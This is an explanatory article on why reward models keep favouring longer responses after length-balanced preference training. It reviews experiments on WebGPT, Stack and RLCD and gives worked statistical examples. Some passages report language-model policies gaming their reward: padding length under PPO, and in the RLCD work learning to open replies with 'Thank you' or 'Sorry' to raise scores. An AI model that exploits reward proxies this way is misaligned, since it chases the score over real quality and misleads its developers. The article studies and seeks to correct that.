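# Why reward models can still favour longer responses after training on length-balanced preference data

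## Length preference in reward models and three ways of changing the training data

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score for quality. Chatbot developers use it in place of human judges, who could never read all the responses a language model produces during training. Reward models often score longer responses higher, and a language model trained on those scores starts to write longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the average response on a question-answering task grew from 100 tokens (the word-pieces that language models read and write) to 230.

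Researchers also tried to stop responses from growing longer by changing the reward model's training data. This removed the preference for length in some cases but not in others. These mixed results are puzzling because of how the training works and what each change does to the data.

### From preference pairs to a policy

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. Singhal and colleagues used three datasets that were labelled in different ways. In WebGPT, which has 19,600 examples of long-form answers to open questions, human annotators chose the better response. In Stack, which contains answers from StackExchange's technical forums, the label depended on the number of upvotes. In RLCD, a set of dialogues, a language model wrote both responses under different instructions, one of them similar to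 "generate unhelpful outputs", and the label depended on which instruction each response was written under.

To get from labels to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns two scores into the probability that one response beats the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big)$$

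Here $x$ is the prompt, $R$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - R(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the two responses have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen one is 2 points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. So training adjusts the reward model strongly for pairs it ranks wrongly and barely at all for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

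This formula does not include length. But the reward model learns any feature that helps it tell chosen from rejected responses, so if the longer response wins more often than not, giving some weight to length lowers the loss. Whether the model favours longer or shorter responses depends on the labels. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores mildly favoured shorter responses, which makes sense if a brief refusal is often the harmless answer.

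The language model that trains on the scores goes by the name of policy. A common training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses from the policy, has the reward model score them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left alone, this would drive the policy towards whatever odd text happens to score best, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

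$$R(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution to this problem:

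$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Every extra $\beta$ points of score multiply a response's weight by $e$, about 2.7. If a reward model adds $\beta$ points for every 50 tokens, making a response 100 tokens longer than another that otherwise scores the same raises its relative weight by a factor of about 7.4. A fairly small increase in score per token can therefore cause a large shift in what the policy writes.

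Something like this happened in the PPO runs of Singhal and colleagues. They sorted responses from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured how much of the rise in score occurred within buckets. On WebGPT, only 2% did, and the rest came from the policy writing longer responses. On Stack, where responses were already close to the length limit before PPO, the within-bucket share was 53%.

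A developer can also use the scores without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this with N = 8 in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. Both PPO and best-of-N selection depend on how a response's score compares with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

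### Measuring the lean towards length

The simplest measure, length-heuristic agreement, is how often the longer response is the one labelled as chosen. Agreement of 50% is no better than chance. Singhal and colleagues found 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% on their three datasets, and Zhao and colleagues report 58% for a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic. A reward model that ranked purely by length would get that 58% of pairs right and the rest wrong, without understanding the text. Zhao and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately for pairs with a longer chosen response and pairs with a longer rejected one.

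A modest lean in the labels does not imply a modest lean in the scores, so the reward model needs a measure of its own. The usual choice is the correlation between score and length, and there are two ways to compute it. For the within-prompt length correlation, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, computed the Pearson correlation of score and length inside each set of eight, and averaged over prompts. The pooled length correlation throws all responses to all prompts together and computes a single coefficient. The two can disagree completely, as a made-up example with two prompts and three responses to each shows:

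| Prompt | Lengths in tokens | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A, a short factual question | 40, 100, 160 | 3, 4, 5 |
| B, an open-ended request | 120, 180, 240 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each prompt, the score rises linearly with length, so the within-prompt correlation is 1. The pooled correlation is 0 because the responses to B are longer and score lower on average, which cancels the rise within each prompt. Best-of-N selection with this reward model would pick the longest response every time, but anyone who looked only at the pooled correlation would conclude that the model ignores length.

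If we add 2 points to every score for prompt B, the pooled correlation rises from 0 to 0.77. The Bradley–Terry loss does not change, because it depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. For the same reason, the rankings within each prompt and the policy that PPO aims for stay the same. Preference pairs therefore do not determine the overall level of each prompt's scores. That level matters for some uses of reward models. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies one of these, in which developers filter a whole dataset, for instance by keeping the top-scoring 30% of responses across all prompts. In that case, a shift for one prompt changes which responses are kept.

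Statisticians have long known this problem from studies that measure the same people several times. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, construct a dataset of ten participants with five measurements each. The correlation within participants is 0.96, while the correlation between the participants' averages is 0.13. A trend across groups can even run opposite to the trend inside every group, which is a form of Simpson's paradox. With reward models the prompts are the groups, and Lamparth and colleagues point to a plausible source of trouble, which is that harder prompts draw longer responses on average. (They also found the two correlations parting in real reward models.)

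The within-prompt correlation is the relevant figure for predicting what a policy will learn, but it measures how consistently the score rises with length, not how steeply. A reward model that always adds 0.01 points per 100 tokens has a correlation of 1 but would hardly affect a policy.

### Three changes to the training pairs

Length balancing is the most direct remedy. It starts from the length difference of each pair, chosen minus rejected, and sorts the pairs into bins 10 tokens wide. It then compares each bin with its mirror image. If the chosen response is about 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it is about 20 tokens shorter, balancing drops pairs from the commoner direction until the counts match. Here is the procedure on an invented set of 100 pairs:

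| Length gap | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter | Kept in each direction | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 tokens | 13 | 15 | 13 | 26 |
| 11–20 tokens | 17 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 21–30 tokens | 18 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 31–40 tokens | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 38 | 76 |

In the first row, the shorter response wins slightly more often, so balancing removes two pairs in which it won. In the other rows, balancing removes 5, 9 and 8 pairs in which the longer response won. This lowers length-heuristic agreement from 60% to 50% but discards 24 pairs, perhaps including some in which the longer response was better.

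Balancing only the totals, without bins, would leave a length signal in the data. If 20 of the 60 pairs with a longer winner were deleted at random, 40 pairs of each kind would remain and agreement would again be 50% overall. But among pairs with a gap of 31–40 tokens, roughly 8 would have a longer winner and 4 a shorter one, so a large gap would still be good evidence that the longer response won. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similarly coarse method. It splits pairs only by whether the chosen response is shorter or not, then resamples the two groups with an adjustable "temperature" that brings their shares closer together. At a temperature of 1, a split of 60 to 40 becomes about 55 to 45. The method also adds a length penalty to the loss as a further safeguard.

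Confidence-based truncation removes whole preference pairs and, despite its name, does not shorten any response. The developer first trains an ordinary reward model on all the data and records how confidently it ranks the chosen response above the rejected one in each pair. The developer then trains a second reward model on a subset picked by confidence. Singhal and colleagues tried several subsets, each with half of the data. Their main results come from the one that keeps pairs with middling confidence and drops those at the extremes. They suspected that a group of "easy" examples might be harming training. Of the 100 invented pairs, 50 would remain. The procedure doesn't take length into account, so length-heuristic agreement among those 50 could be higher or lower than before.

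Random-pairing augmentation adds preference pairs instead of removing them. Each new pair labels a prompt's rejected response as better than a chosen response to some other prompt. For a question about boiling eggs, for example, a weak answer about eggs is preferred to an excellent answer about mortgages. The aim is to teach the reward model that relevance to the prompt matters more than style. Singhal and colleagues added 25% extra data in this way and saw similar patterns with 50%.

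As a side effect, augmentation slightly reduces the length imbalance. In the invented set, the chosen response is on average nearly 6 tokens longer than the rejected one, assuming each gap is near the middle of its bin. The added pairs take their winners from the rejected responses and their losers from the chosen ones, so their winners are on average nearly 6 tokens shorter. Adding 25 such pairs to the original 100 reduces the winner's average length advantage to about 3.4 tokens. It is less clear how much this helps the reward model, because off-topic responses are easy to spot and a pair has little effect on training once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin.

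### What balancing guarantees

Of the three changes, only length balancing comes with a guarantee about length. Over the whole training set, knowing which response is longer, and by how much, no longer helps to predict the label. A reward model whose score is just $w$ times the number of tokens shows why. Let $\Delta$ be the length of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss is then the average of $\log(1 + e^{-w\Delta})$, and its slope at $w = 0$ is minus one half of the average $\Delta$. Before balancing, the average $\Delta$ is positive, so the loss falls as $w$ rises above zero and training produces a preference for length. After balancing, every positive $\Delta$ is matched by a negative one of the same size, to within the width of a bin. The slope at zero vanishes, and because the loss is convex in $w$, it is lowest there.

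Even when the length differences between chosen and rejected responses balance out, length can still predict which response was chosen. Suppose that in half the pairs the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 80, while in the other half the chosen response has 300 and the rejected one has 320. The differences balance exactly, but choosing the response closer to 200 tokens gets every pair right.

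Other features can still predict which response was chosen in the remaining pairs. If the chosen response is more detailed or lists more items in most of the 76 surviving pairs, the reward model will learn to reward detail or items, and both tend to increase with length when a policy writes new responses. Data that is balanced overall can also be unbalanced for particular kinds of prompt. For example, the longer response might usually be preferred for recipe requests and usually be rejected for yes-or-no questions. These patterns cancel out in the totals, but the reward model takes the prompt as input and can learn both, so a policy that mostly gets recipe requests will mostly be rewarded for longer responses. Finally, only the training pairs are balanced, and the policy is trained on scores for new responses. These may be longer than any in the training set and may combine length with other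 features differently.

Singhal and colleagues found that balancing the training data by length removed the preference for longer responses on two of their three datasets. On the third, RLCD, nearly all of the preference remained, even though the difference in length no longer predicted the label.

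## What length preference remained after each change

That result comes from the founding experiment on this question, which is old for this field. Singhal and colleagues published it in October 2023 and revised it in July 2024. They built almost all their reward models on LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model from early 2023. For each dataset, they trained one reward model on the original pairs and others on the changed pairs. They stopped training when accuracy on held-out pairs no longer rose, usually after one or two passes through the data.

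Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher, so a coin flip gets 50%. The length correlations are calculated within each prompt, over eight sampled responses. The last row is for a rule that always picks the longer response, so its accuracy equals each dataset's length-heuristic agreement.

| Training pairs | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
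|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Length balancing | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Confidence-based truncation | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |
| Random-pairing augmentation | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |
| None (longer response wins) | 55.7% | 1 | 59.6% | 1 | 63.1% | 1 |

A correlation computed from eight points is noisy. Even if score and length were unrelated, the coefficient for a single prompt would typically be almost 0.4 above or below zero, so only the average over many prompts is informative. Singhal and colleagues give no error bars for these averages, and a difference of a few hundredths between two cells may be noise.

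### Length balancing on the three datasets

On WebGPT, balancing took the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%. The held-out set had about 1,600 pairs, so 95% of the time guessing would score within about 2.5 points of 50%, and the balanced reward model is right at the edge of that range. It was also less accurate than always picking the longer response. A reward model whose scores are nearly arbitrary won't favour length or much else, so this result is weak evidence that balancing can remove the length preference without harming the rest of the model's judgement.

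Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the test data. Singhal and colleagues tested every reward model on the same held-out pairs, in which the longer response was presumably still preferred more often than not. A reward model that stops using length loses a signal that helps on this test, so its accuracy can fall even if it assesses everything else as well as before.

WebGPT's reward model suffered most from balancing, probably less because it lost data than because there was little besides length to learn. Balancing keeps at most two pairs for every pair in which the shorter response won, so it discards at least 11% of the pairs on WebGPT, 19% on Stack and 26% on RLCD (ignoring pairs of equal length). The bins push the true figures higher, but WebGPT may well have lost the smallest share. The original WebGPT reward model beat the rule of always picking the longer response by only 5.8 points,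 against 10.4 on Stack and 16.9 on RLCD.

Stack is the case where balancing worked. The correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09. Accuracy dropped 8 points to 61.9%, but on a held-out set of 10,000 pairs that is still far above chance and slightly better than the longer-wins rule. The reward model reached this accuracy without favouring longer responses, so a model of this size can learn something about quality that is independent of length, at least from technical answers labelled by upvotes.

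On RLCD, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The reward model did learn, since its accuracy was 73.1%, the highest of the three balanced models. It must have learned something other than the length gap that makes its scores rise with length.

The bin width could account for a small part of this. Within a bin, pairs where the longer response won might still have slightly larger length differences than pairs where it lost. The bins are 10 tokens wide on every dataset, but the average response has 236 tokens on Stack and only 45 on RLCD, and a few tokens matter more when responses are short. Still, this effect seems unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.62.

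Balancing can therefore remove the preference for length. But because the WebGPT reward model had learned almost nothing, the experiment gives only one clear success and one clear failure, which is weak evidence for any general claim about what balancing does.

### Truncation and augmentation

Confidence-based truncation lowered the correlation much less than balancing did on WebGPT (0.72 to 0.67), but more than balancing did on RLCD (0.67 to 0.57). The drop was large only on Stack, from 0.55 to 0.31. However, accuracy on Stack also fell from 70% to 59.5%, about what the longer-wins rule gets. Truncation discards half the pairs, so some of the lost accuracy may come from having less data. The results don't include a reward model trained on a random half of the pairs, which would settle this. Because truncation doesn't balance the pairs for length, a correlation that remains afterwards is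 less puzzling than the one that remained on RLCD after balancing.

Random-pairing augmentation was the only change that lowered the correlation with length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. The correlation fell by about half on WebGPT, a third on Stack, and a little over a third on RLCD. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points on Stack, which is more than noise, and stayed at 80% on RLCD. The 1-point gain on WebGPT was within the noise. Some preference for length remained on every dataset, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43.

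The added pairs lowered the correlation on RLCD to 0.43, while balancing left it at 0.62. Balancing removes the length imbalance altogether and the added pairs offset it only slightly, so their effect on length balance can't fully explain the lower correlation. Perhaps most of the reduction comes from what the reward model learns about relevance, which the pairs were added to teach.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea by shuffling the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two responses and four from two other prompts. This yields up to 14 new pairs for each original one. An on-topic response beats an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses tie. The 2023 augmentation did not include these ties. Training on them corrects the reward model when it scores a long off-topic response above a short one.

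Liu and colleagues present a proof that a model trained on the original and the added pairs cannot base its preferences on context-free artifacts, which are features such as length or formatting whose effect doesn't depend on the prompt. The proof doesn't rule out every preference for length. For example, a reward model could give every off-topic response a score of 0 and every on-topic response a score of 10 plus a bonus for each token. It would get all the added pairs right, including ties, and still prefer the longer of two on-topic responses. The proof doesn't exclude this bonus because it applies only to on-topic responses and so depends on the prompt. Such a bonus would also explain why the simpler augmentation reduced the correlation without removing it.

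Liu and colleagues trained a ranking model that reads both responses together and picks one, unlike a reward model that scores each response separately. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. They also trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with those of a strong reference model, the policies' win rate, statistically corrected for length, rose from 33.46% to 52.49%. Because of the correction, longer responses alone are unlikely to explain the gain. Neither figure measures how much preference for length the ranking model kept.

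### The policies that learned from these scores

A reward model's correlation with length only predicts how a policy trained on it will behave, so Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with each reward model and measured the average response length. In a simulated evaluation on 500 prompts, 12 "annotators" built on OpenAI's models chose between each policy's response and standard PPO's. Standard PPO has a win rate of 50% by definition. An asterisk marks a win rate that differs from 50% by a statistically significant amount at the 5% level.

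| Policy | WebGPT length | WebGPT win rate | Stack length | Stack win rate | RLCD length | RLCD win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 | 42%* | 203 | 42%* | 59 | 37%* |
| PPO, unchanged pairs | 230 | 50% | 257 | 50% | 94 | 50% |
| PPO, length balancing | no result | no result | 148 | 57%* | 82 | 44%* |
| PPO, truncation | 141 | 44%* | 244 | 44%* | 97 | 50% |
| PPO, augmentation | 139 | 49% | 256 | 58%* | 112 | 44%* |

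The WebGPT entry is probably missing because the run failed. Elsewhere in their paper, Singhal and colleagues leave out runs in which PPO couldn't raise the reward, and a reward model with an accuracy of 52.6% gives PPO very little useful signal.

On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, 55 fewer than before PPO, and won 57% of comparisons against a policy that averaged 257. The reward model's scores had only a slight negative correlation with length (−0.09), but PPO amplifies slight preferences, and the policy's responses became much shorter.

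The balanced policy may have won partly because it finished its answers. The researchers capped responses at 256 tokens, and standard PPO averaged 257, so practically all its responses hit the cap. Two of the three post-PPO Stack answers they print break off mid-sentence. Finishing answers can't be the only way to win, since the augmentation policy was also at the cap and won 58%. Because of the cap, augmentation's average of 256 tokens doesn't show whether its remaining preference for length was weaker than before.

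On RLCD, PPO with the balanced reward model produced responses of 82 tokens, compared with 59 before PPO and 94 with the original reward model, so about two thirds of the growth in length remained. The win rate was 44%, significantly below that of standard PPO. Singhal and colleagues also tried leaving the training pairs unchanged and subtracting a length penalty from the score during PPO. On RLCD, this produced responses of 72 tokens with the same 44% win rate, so the penalty limited length better than balancing did.

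It would be easy to read the 44% as a loss of quality, but the simulated annotators may favour longer responses themselves. Singhal and colleagues tested how far length alone can go by replacing the learned reward with

$$R^{*}(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when a response has exactly $L$ tokens and does not depend on content at all. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Against the policy from before PPO, the length-only policies won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, and the policies from standard PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%.

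However, the annotators did not judge by length alone. When the researchers sampled eight responses from the starting policy and kept the longest, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. They suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model stops the policy from padding its responses with repetition, so it has to become more descriptive to write longer ones. Either way, a policy that writes less may lose comparisons for reasons largely unrelated to how well the reward model judges content.

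The table also shows that the correlation predicts length poorly. Truncation barely changed the correlation on WebGPT, yet the average response fell from 230 tokens to 141. On RLCD, augmentation lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy wrote longer responses than with the original reward model, 112 tokens instead of 94.

One likely reason is that the correlation doesn't show how steeply the score rises with length. In the PPO objective, dividing all the scores by three has the same effect as tripling the penalty $\beta$. Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty in a separate run on WebGPT with the original reward model, whose correlation was 0.72, and the average length dropped to 120 tokens. A reward model whose scores vary less after truncation could therefore shorten responses even if its preference for length is no weaker. This explanation fits less well for RLCD, where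 tripling the penalty left responses at 97 tokens. The longer responses after augmentation remain unexplained.

### Later experiments with balanced pairs or shortened text

The 2023 experiment covers one family of small models. To check the effect of scale, Singhal and colleagues also trained reward models on the larger LLaMA-2 13B. These were only marginally more accurate, and they did not report length correlations or results after balancing for them.

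Zhang and colleagues are among the few to have balanced training pairs since then, but their aim was to pick the most useful pairs from datasets with separate labels for criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. They train a small reward model for each criterion, use it to score the pairs labelled under the other criteria, and keep the pairs on which the criteria agree most. They then train a policy on those pairs with DPO. If the small reward models favoured length, the selection would fill up with pairs in which the longer response won.

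Their coarse balancing comes with a penalty in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - \rho\,\Delta\big)$$

$\Delta$ is the length difference, chosen minus rejected, and $\rho$ is the penalty per token. When the trained model judges a new pair, Zhang and colleagues subtract $\rho\,\Delta$ again. With $\rho = 0.001$, which matches their main results, a response that is 100 tokens longer loses 0.1 points.

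The penalty is weaker than it looks because the reward model can learn to cancel it. The loss above is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the adjusted score $s(x,y) = r(x,y) - \rho \cdot \text{len}(y)$, and the later judgements also depend only on $s$. If the model learns to add $\rho$ points per token to $r$, $s$ is the same as if there had been no penalty. The penalty can make a difference only because training stops before that happens. It initially biases $s$ towards shorter responses, and one pass over 30% of the pairs may not be enough to undo that bias.

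In practice it did make a difference. Zhang and colleagues varied $\rho$ and measured the win rate of the final policy on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training pairs for the policy | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.001$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | All pairs, no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.70% | 13.81% | 11.85% | 9.33% |
| HelpSteer | 6.91% | 7.55% | 7.43% | 5.55% |

With $\rho = 0$, only the balanced sampling remains, and it already does better than using all the pairs, although part of that improvement comes from selecting pairs by agreement between criteria. Adding a small penalty improves the results further, which suggests that balanced sampling left some preference for length in the small reward models. This evidence is indirect, because a win rate can rise for other reasons, and the gain on HelpSteer is small.

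A second ablation removes both the balancing and the penalty. The results are win scores, calculated as wins minus losses, divided by the number of prompts, plus 1, so a score of 1 means parity with the baseline. With 30% of the pairs selected from the version of UltraFeedback with the fewest conflicts, the corrected method scored 1.24 and the uncorrected one 1.19. With 50% selected, the corrected method scored 1.22 and the uncorrected one 1.27. Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrowing and reversal at larger selections to a judge that tends to favour longer responses, and they found that their method kept its lead on the length-corrected win rate. Neither difference is large, since the scores vary by about 0.05 across the five test sets.

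Their plots of the selected pairs show the effect on length more clearly. Without the two corrections, the selection strongly favoured pairs in which the chosen response was much longer, and adding them weakened this preference. The ablation can't separate the effect of the balancing from that of the penalty. Their outcome measures are win rates and selected pairs, not the correlation between score and length.

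A more drastic remedy would be to cut both responses in a pair to the same number of tokens, which leaves no length difference to learn from. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, come close to this. (Their truncation does cut text, unlike the confidence-based kind.) They trained reward models based on Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, on only the first part of each response and tested them on RewardBench:

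| Share of each response kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow | SHP (written by people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 70.6% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 69.9% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 67.1% |

A reward model trained on half of each response thus did about as well as one trained on full responses, or better. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence about which response is better is near the beginning. If so, a reward model could in principle be almost as accurate without using the length of the whole response.

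The experiment cut each response by the same share, not to the same length. A pair with 400 and 200 tokens becomes one with 200 and 100, so the longer response stays longer. Length-heuristic agreement is therefore unchanged, except where rounding creates ties. The absolute gap is smaller, but a reward model could compensate by weighting each token more. The experiment shows how little text a reward model needs, but not whether it would stop favouring length if the lengths were equal. No known experiment cuts both responses to equal length and then measures the correlation with length.

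Bu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a second balancing experiment. According to Lamparth and colleagues, balancing in that experiment lowered the correlation and the accuracy, and more than doubled the failures on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

Most other recent work changes the training objective rather than the preference pairs. Zhao and colleagues do this with their bias fitting, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a regularization term to the reward model's loss, which gave better policies than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. However, *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that existing techniques for separating length from quality often overcorrect and hurt downstream performance.

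No one appears to have repeated the full 2023 comparison on reward models from 2025 or 2026, measuring the correlation within prompts before and after each change. Doing so would take little compute, at least at the original scale. On two GPUs, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model in about one hour on WebGPT, three on RLCD and six on Stack.

The baseline length preference may also have changed since 2023. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic training dataset, checked 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The reward model's preferred response was the longest of the five for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance, and was on average 7.5% longer than the rejected one. The correlation between score and length was 0.31, well below the 0.55 to 0.72 of the unbalanced LLaMA-7B models. However, it was calculated across all prompts together, so the correlation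 within prompts could be considerably higher or lower.

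## Explanation one: features that go with length carry the preference

A reward model can favour longer responses without giving any weight to length itself. If detail still predicts the preference label well after balancing, the model learns to reward detail. Detail is a correlated proxy, meaning a feature that tends to rise with length, so the model's scores rise with length much as they would if it were counting tokens. The number of list items and structure such as headings or bold text may also be correlated proxies.

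This problem is called omitted-variable bias. When an analysis relates an outcome to one variable and leaves out another that is related to both, the estimate mixes the effects of the two variables. Length balancing makes the overall relation between length and winning zero, but this can happen because two effects cancel. For example, longer responses may win more often because they contain more detail and less often because they ramble.

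### A score made of several features

The simplest case is a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of length $L$ and some other features $f_1, \dots, f_k$, such as the number of items or the amount of detail:

$$R = w_L L + w_1 f_1 + \dots + w_k f_k$$

Over a set of responses to one prompt, the covariance of score and length (which has the same sign as their correlation) is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R, L) = w_L\,\mathrm{Var}(L) + \sum_{j} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_j, L)$$

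If the reward model ignores length, $w_L$ is zero and the first term disappears. The sum remains, and it is positive whenever the model mostly rewards features that rise with length. With a single proxy $f$, the covariance is zero only if

$$w_L = -\,w_f\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}$$

The fraction is how much the proxy typically rises with each extra token. The reward model therefore needs a negative weight on length, rather than a weight of zero, to cancel the credit that a typical extra token earns through the proxy.

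So whether a reward model relies on length depends on how reliance is defined. Lamparth and colleagues define it as the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the score, fitted with all the features at once. By that definition, a model that only counts list items has a length coefficient of zero and doesn't rely on length, even though its scores rise with length. One standard fix estimates the length coefficient and subtracts that term from the score, but it wouldn't change this model's scores.

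### One hundred balanced pairs

Suppose 100 pairs remain after balancing, all with the same length gap. The two responses in each pair also differ in how many items they list.

| | Winner has more items | Winner has fewer items | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner is longer | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Winner is shorter | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| All | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The longer response wins half the time, so length alone doesn't predict the label. The response with more items wins 65% of the time. The longer response has more items in 75 pairs, of which it wins 45 and loses 30.

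Suppose first that a reward model's only input is which response has more items. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability matches the 65%, which happens when the response with more items scores $\ln(65/35) = 0.62$ higher. The longer response is 0.62 ahead in 75 pairs and 0.62 behind in 25, so it scores 0.31 higher on average. The model therefore favours longer responses, even though length doesn't predict the label in the training data and isn't an input to the model.

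A reward model that can see both features does better, because the pairs contain a pattern that the first model misses. The response with more items wins 60% of the time when it is also the longer one (45 of 75) and 80% of the time when it is the shorter one (20 of 25). At a given number of items, length counts against a response. Fitting both percentages gives two equations:

$$w_{\text{items}} + w_{\text{length}} = \ln(45/30) = 0.41$$

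$$w_{\text{items}} - w_{\text{length}} = \ln(20/5) = 1.39$$

The solution has weights of about +0.90 on items and −0.49 on length. The longer response now leads by 0.41 in 75 pairs and trails by 1.39 in 25, for an average margin of −0.04. The fraction in the covariance formula is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 here, so an average margin of exactly zero would take a length weight of −0.45, close to the fitted −0.49. The model gives the longer response an average win probability of exactly 50%, as in the data.

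Even so, this model ranks the longer response first in 75 of the 100 pairs, just as the items-only model does. It scores the longer response slightly higher in those pairs and the shorter one much higher in the other 25. The within-prompt length correlation wouldn't show the correction either. With two responses per prompt, each correlation is +1 or −1 however small the score gap, so the average is 0.5 for both models.

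How often the trained policy writes the longer response depends on $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write either response in a pair. By the formula for the optimal policy, the trained policy then writes the longer response 50% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 66% with $\beta = 0.2$, and 74% with $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ falls, the policy gets closer to always choosing the response with the higher reward, so the size of the reward gap matters less.

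A real reward model also probably would not learn the full correction. In the example, using items lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.647, and adding length lowers it only slightly further, to 0.630. The correction doesn't change which response ranks first, so accuracy is 65% with or without it. A developer who stops training when held-out accuracy stops rising, as Singhal and colleagues did, therefore has no reason to continue until the model has learned the correction. If longer responses still win more often in the held-out pairs, penalizing length could even lower accuracy.

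This explanation requires some proxy for length to predict the label independently of length. If the response with more items won half the time regardless of its length, both models would learn weights of zero and the preference for longer responses would not return. For longer responses to score higher on average, the reward model must also make too little use of length to correct for the proxy.

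The example also shows how a repair can increase the length bias. If a developer subtracted the length term from the model with both weights, only the 0.90 points for having more items would remain. The longer response would then lead by 0.45 on average, whereas before the repair it trailed by 0.04.

### How RLCD makes its pairs

The RLCD dataset most needs an explanation, because its correlation between score and length barely fell after balancing. The name stands for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, which *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a way to make preference pairs without human annotators.

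They take a conversation that ends where the assistant should reply and make two versions of it, with "(giving a helpful response)" before the assistant's reply in one and "(giving an unhelpful response)" in the other. To sharpen the contrast, they attach the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns. A LLaMA model that has not been trained as an assistant then continues both versions. The response to the "helpful" version automatically becomes the chosen one, without any person or model checking whether it is better.

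Yang and colleagues kept the wording of the two prompts as similar as possible, so that the responses would differ in helpfulness and little else. But the responses can still differ in other ways. If the language model habitually does something when told to be unhelpful, that habit will appear in the losing response in pair after pair, whether or not it has much to do with helpfulness. They had a similar problem with their harmlessness data. In early experiments, the model quickly learned to raise the reward by opening most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts.

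With the helpfulness prompts, vagueness would be an obvious habit, since a language model can be unhelpful by dodging the question. Several of the printed examples look like this. When a user asks for the plot of *Gone Girl*, the chosen response is a full paragraph about Nick Dunne and his missing wife, and the rejected one is a remark about having forgotten. Balancing would offset this pair with one whose rejected response is longer by the same amount. The remaining question is whether the chosen response is also the more detailed one when it is shorter.

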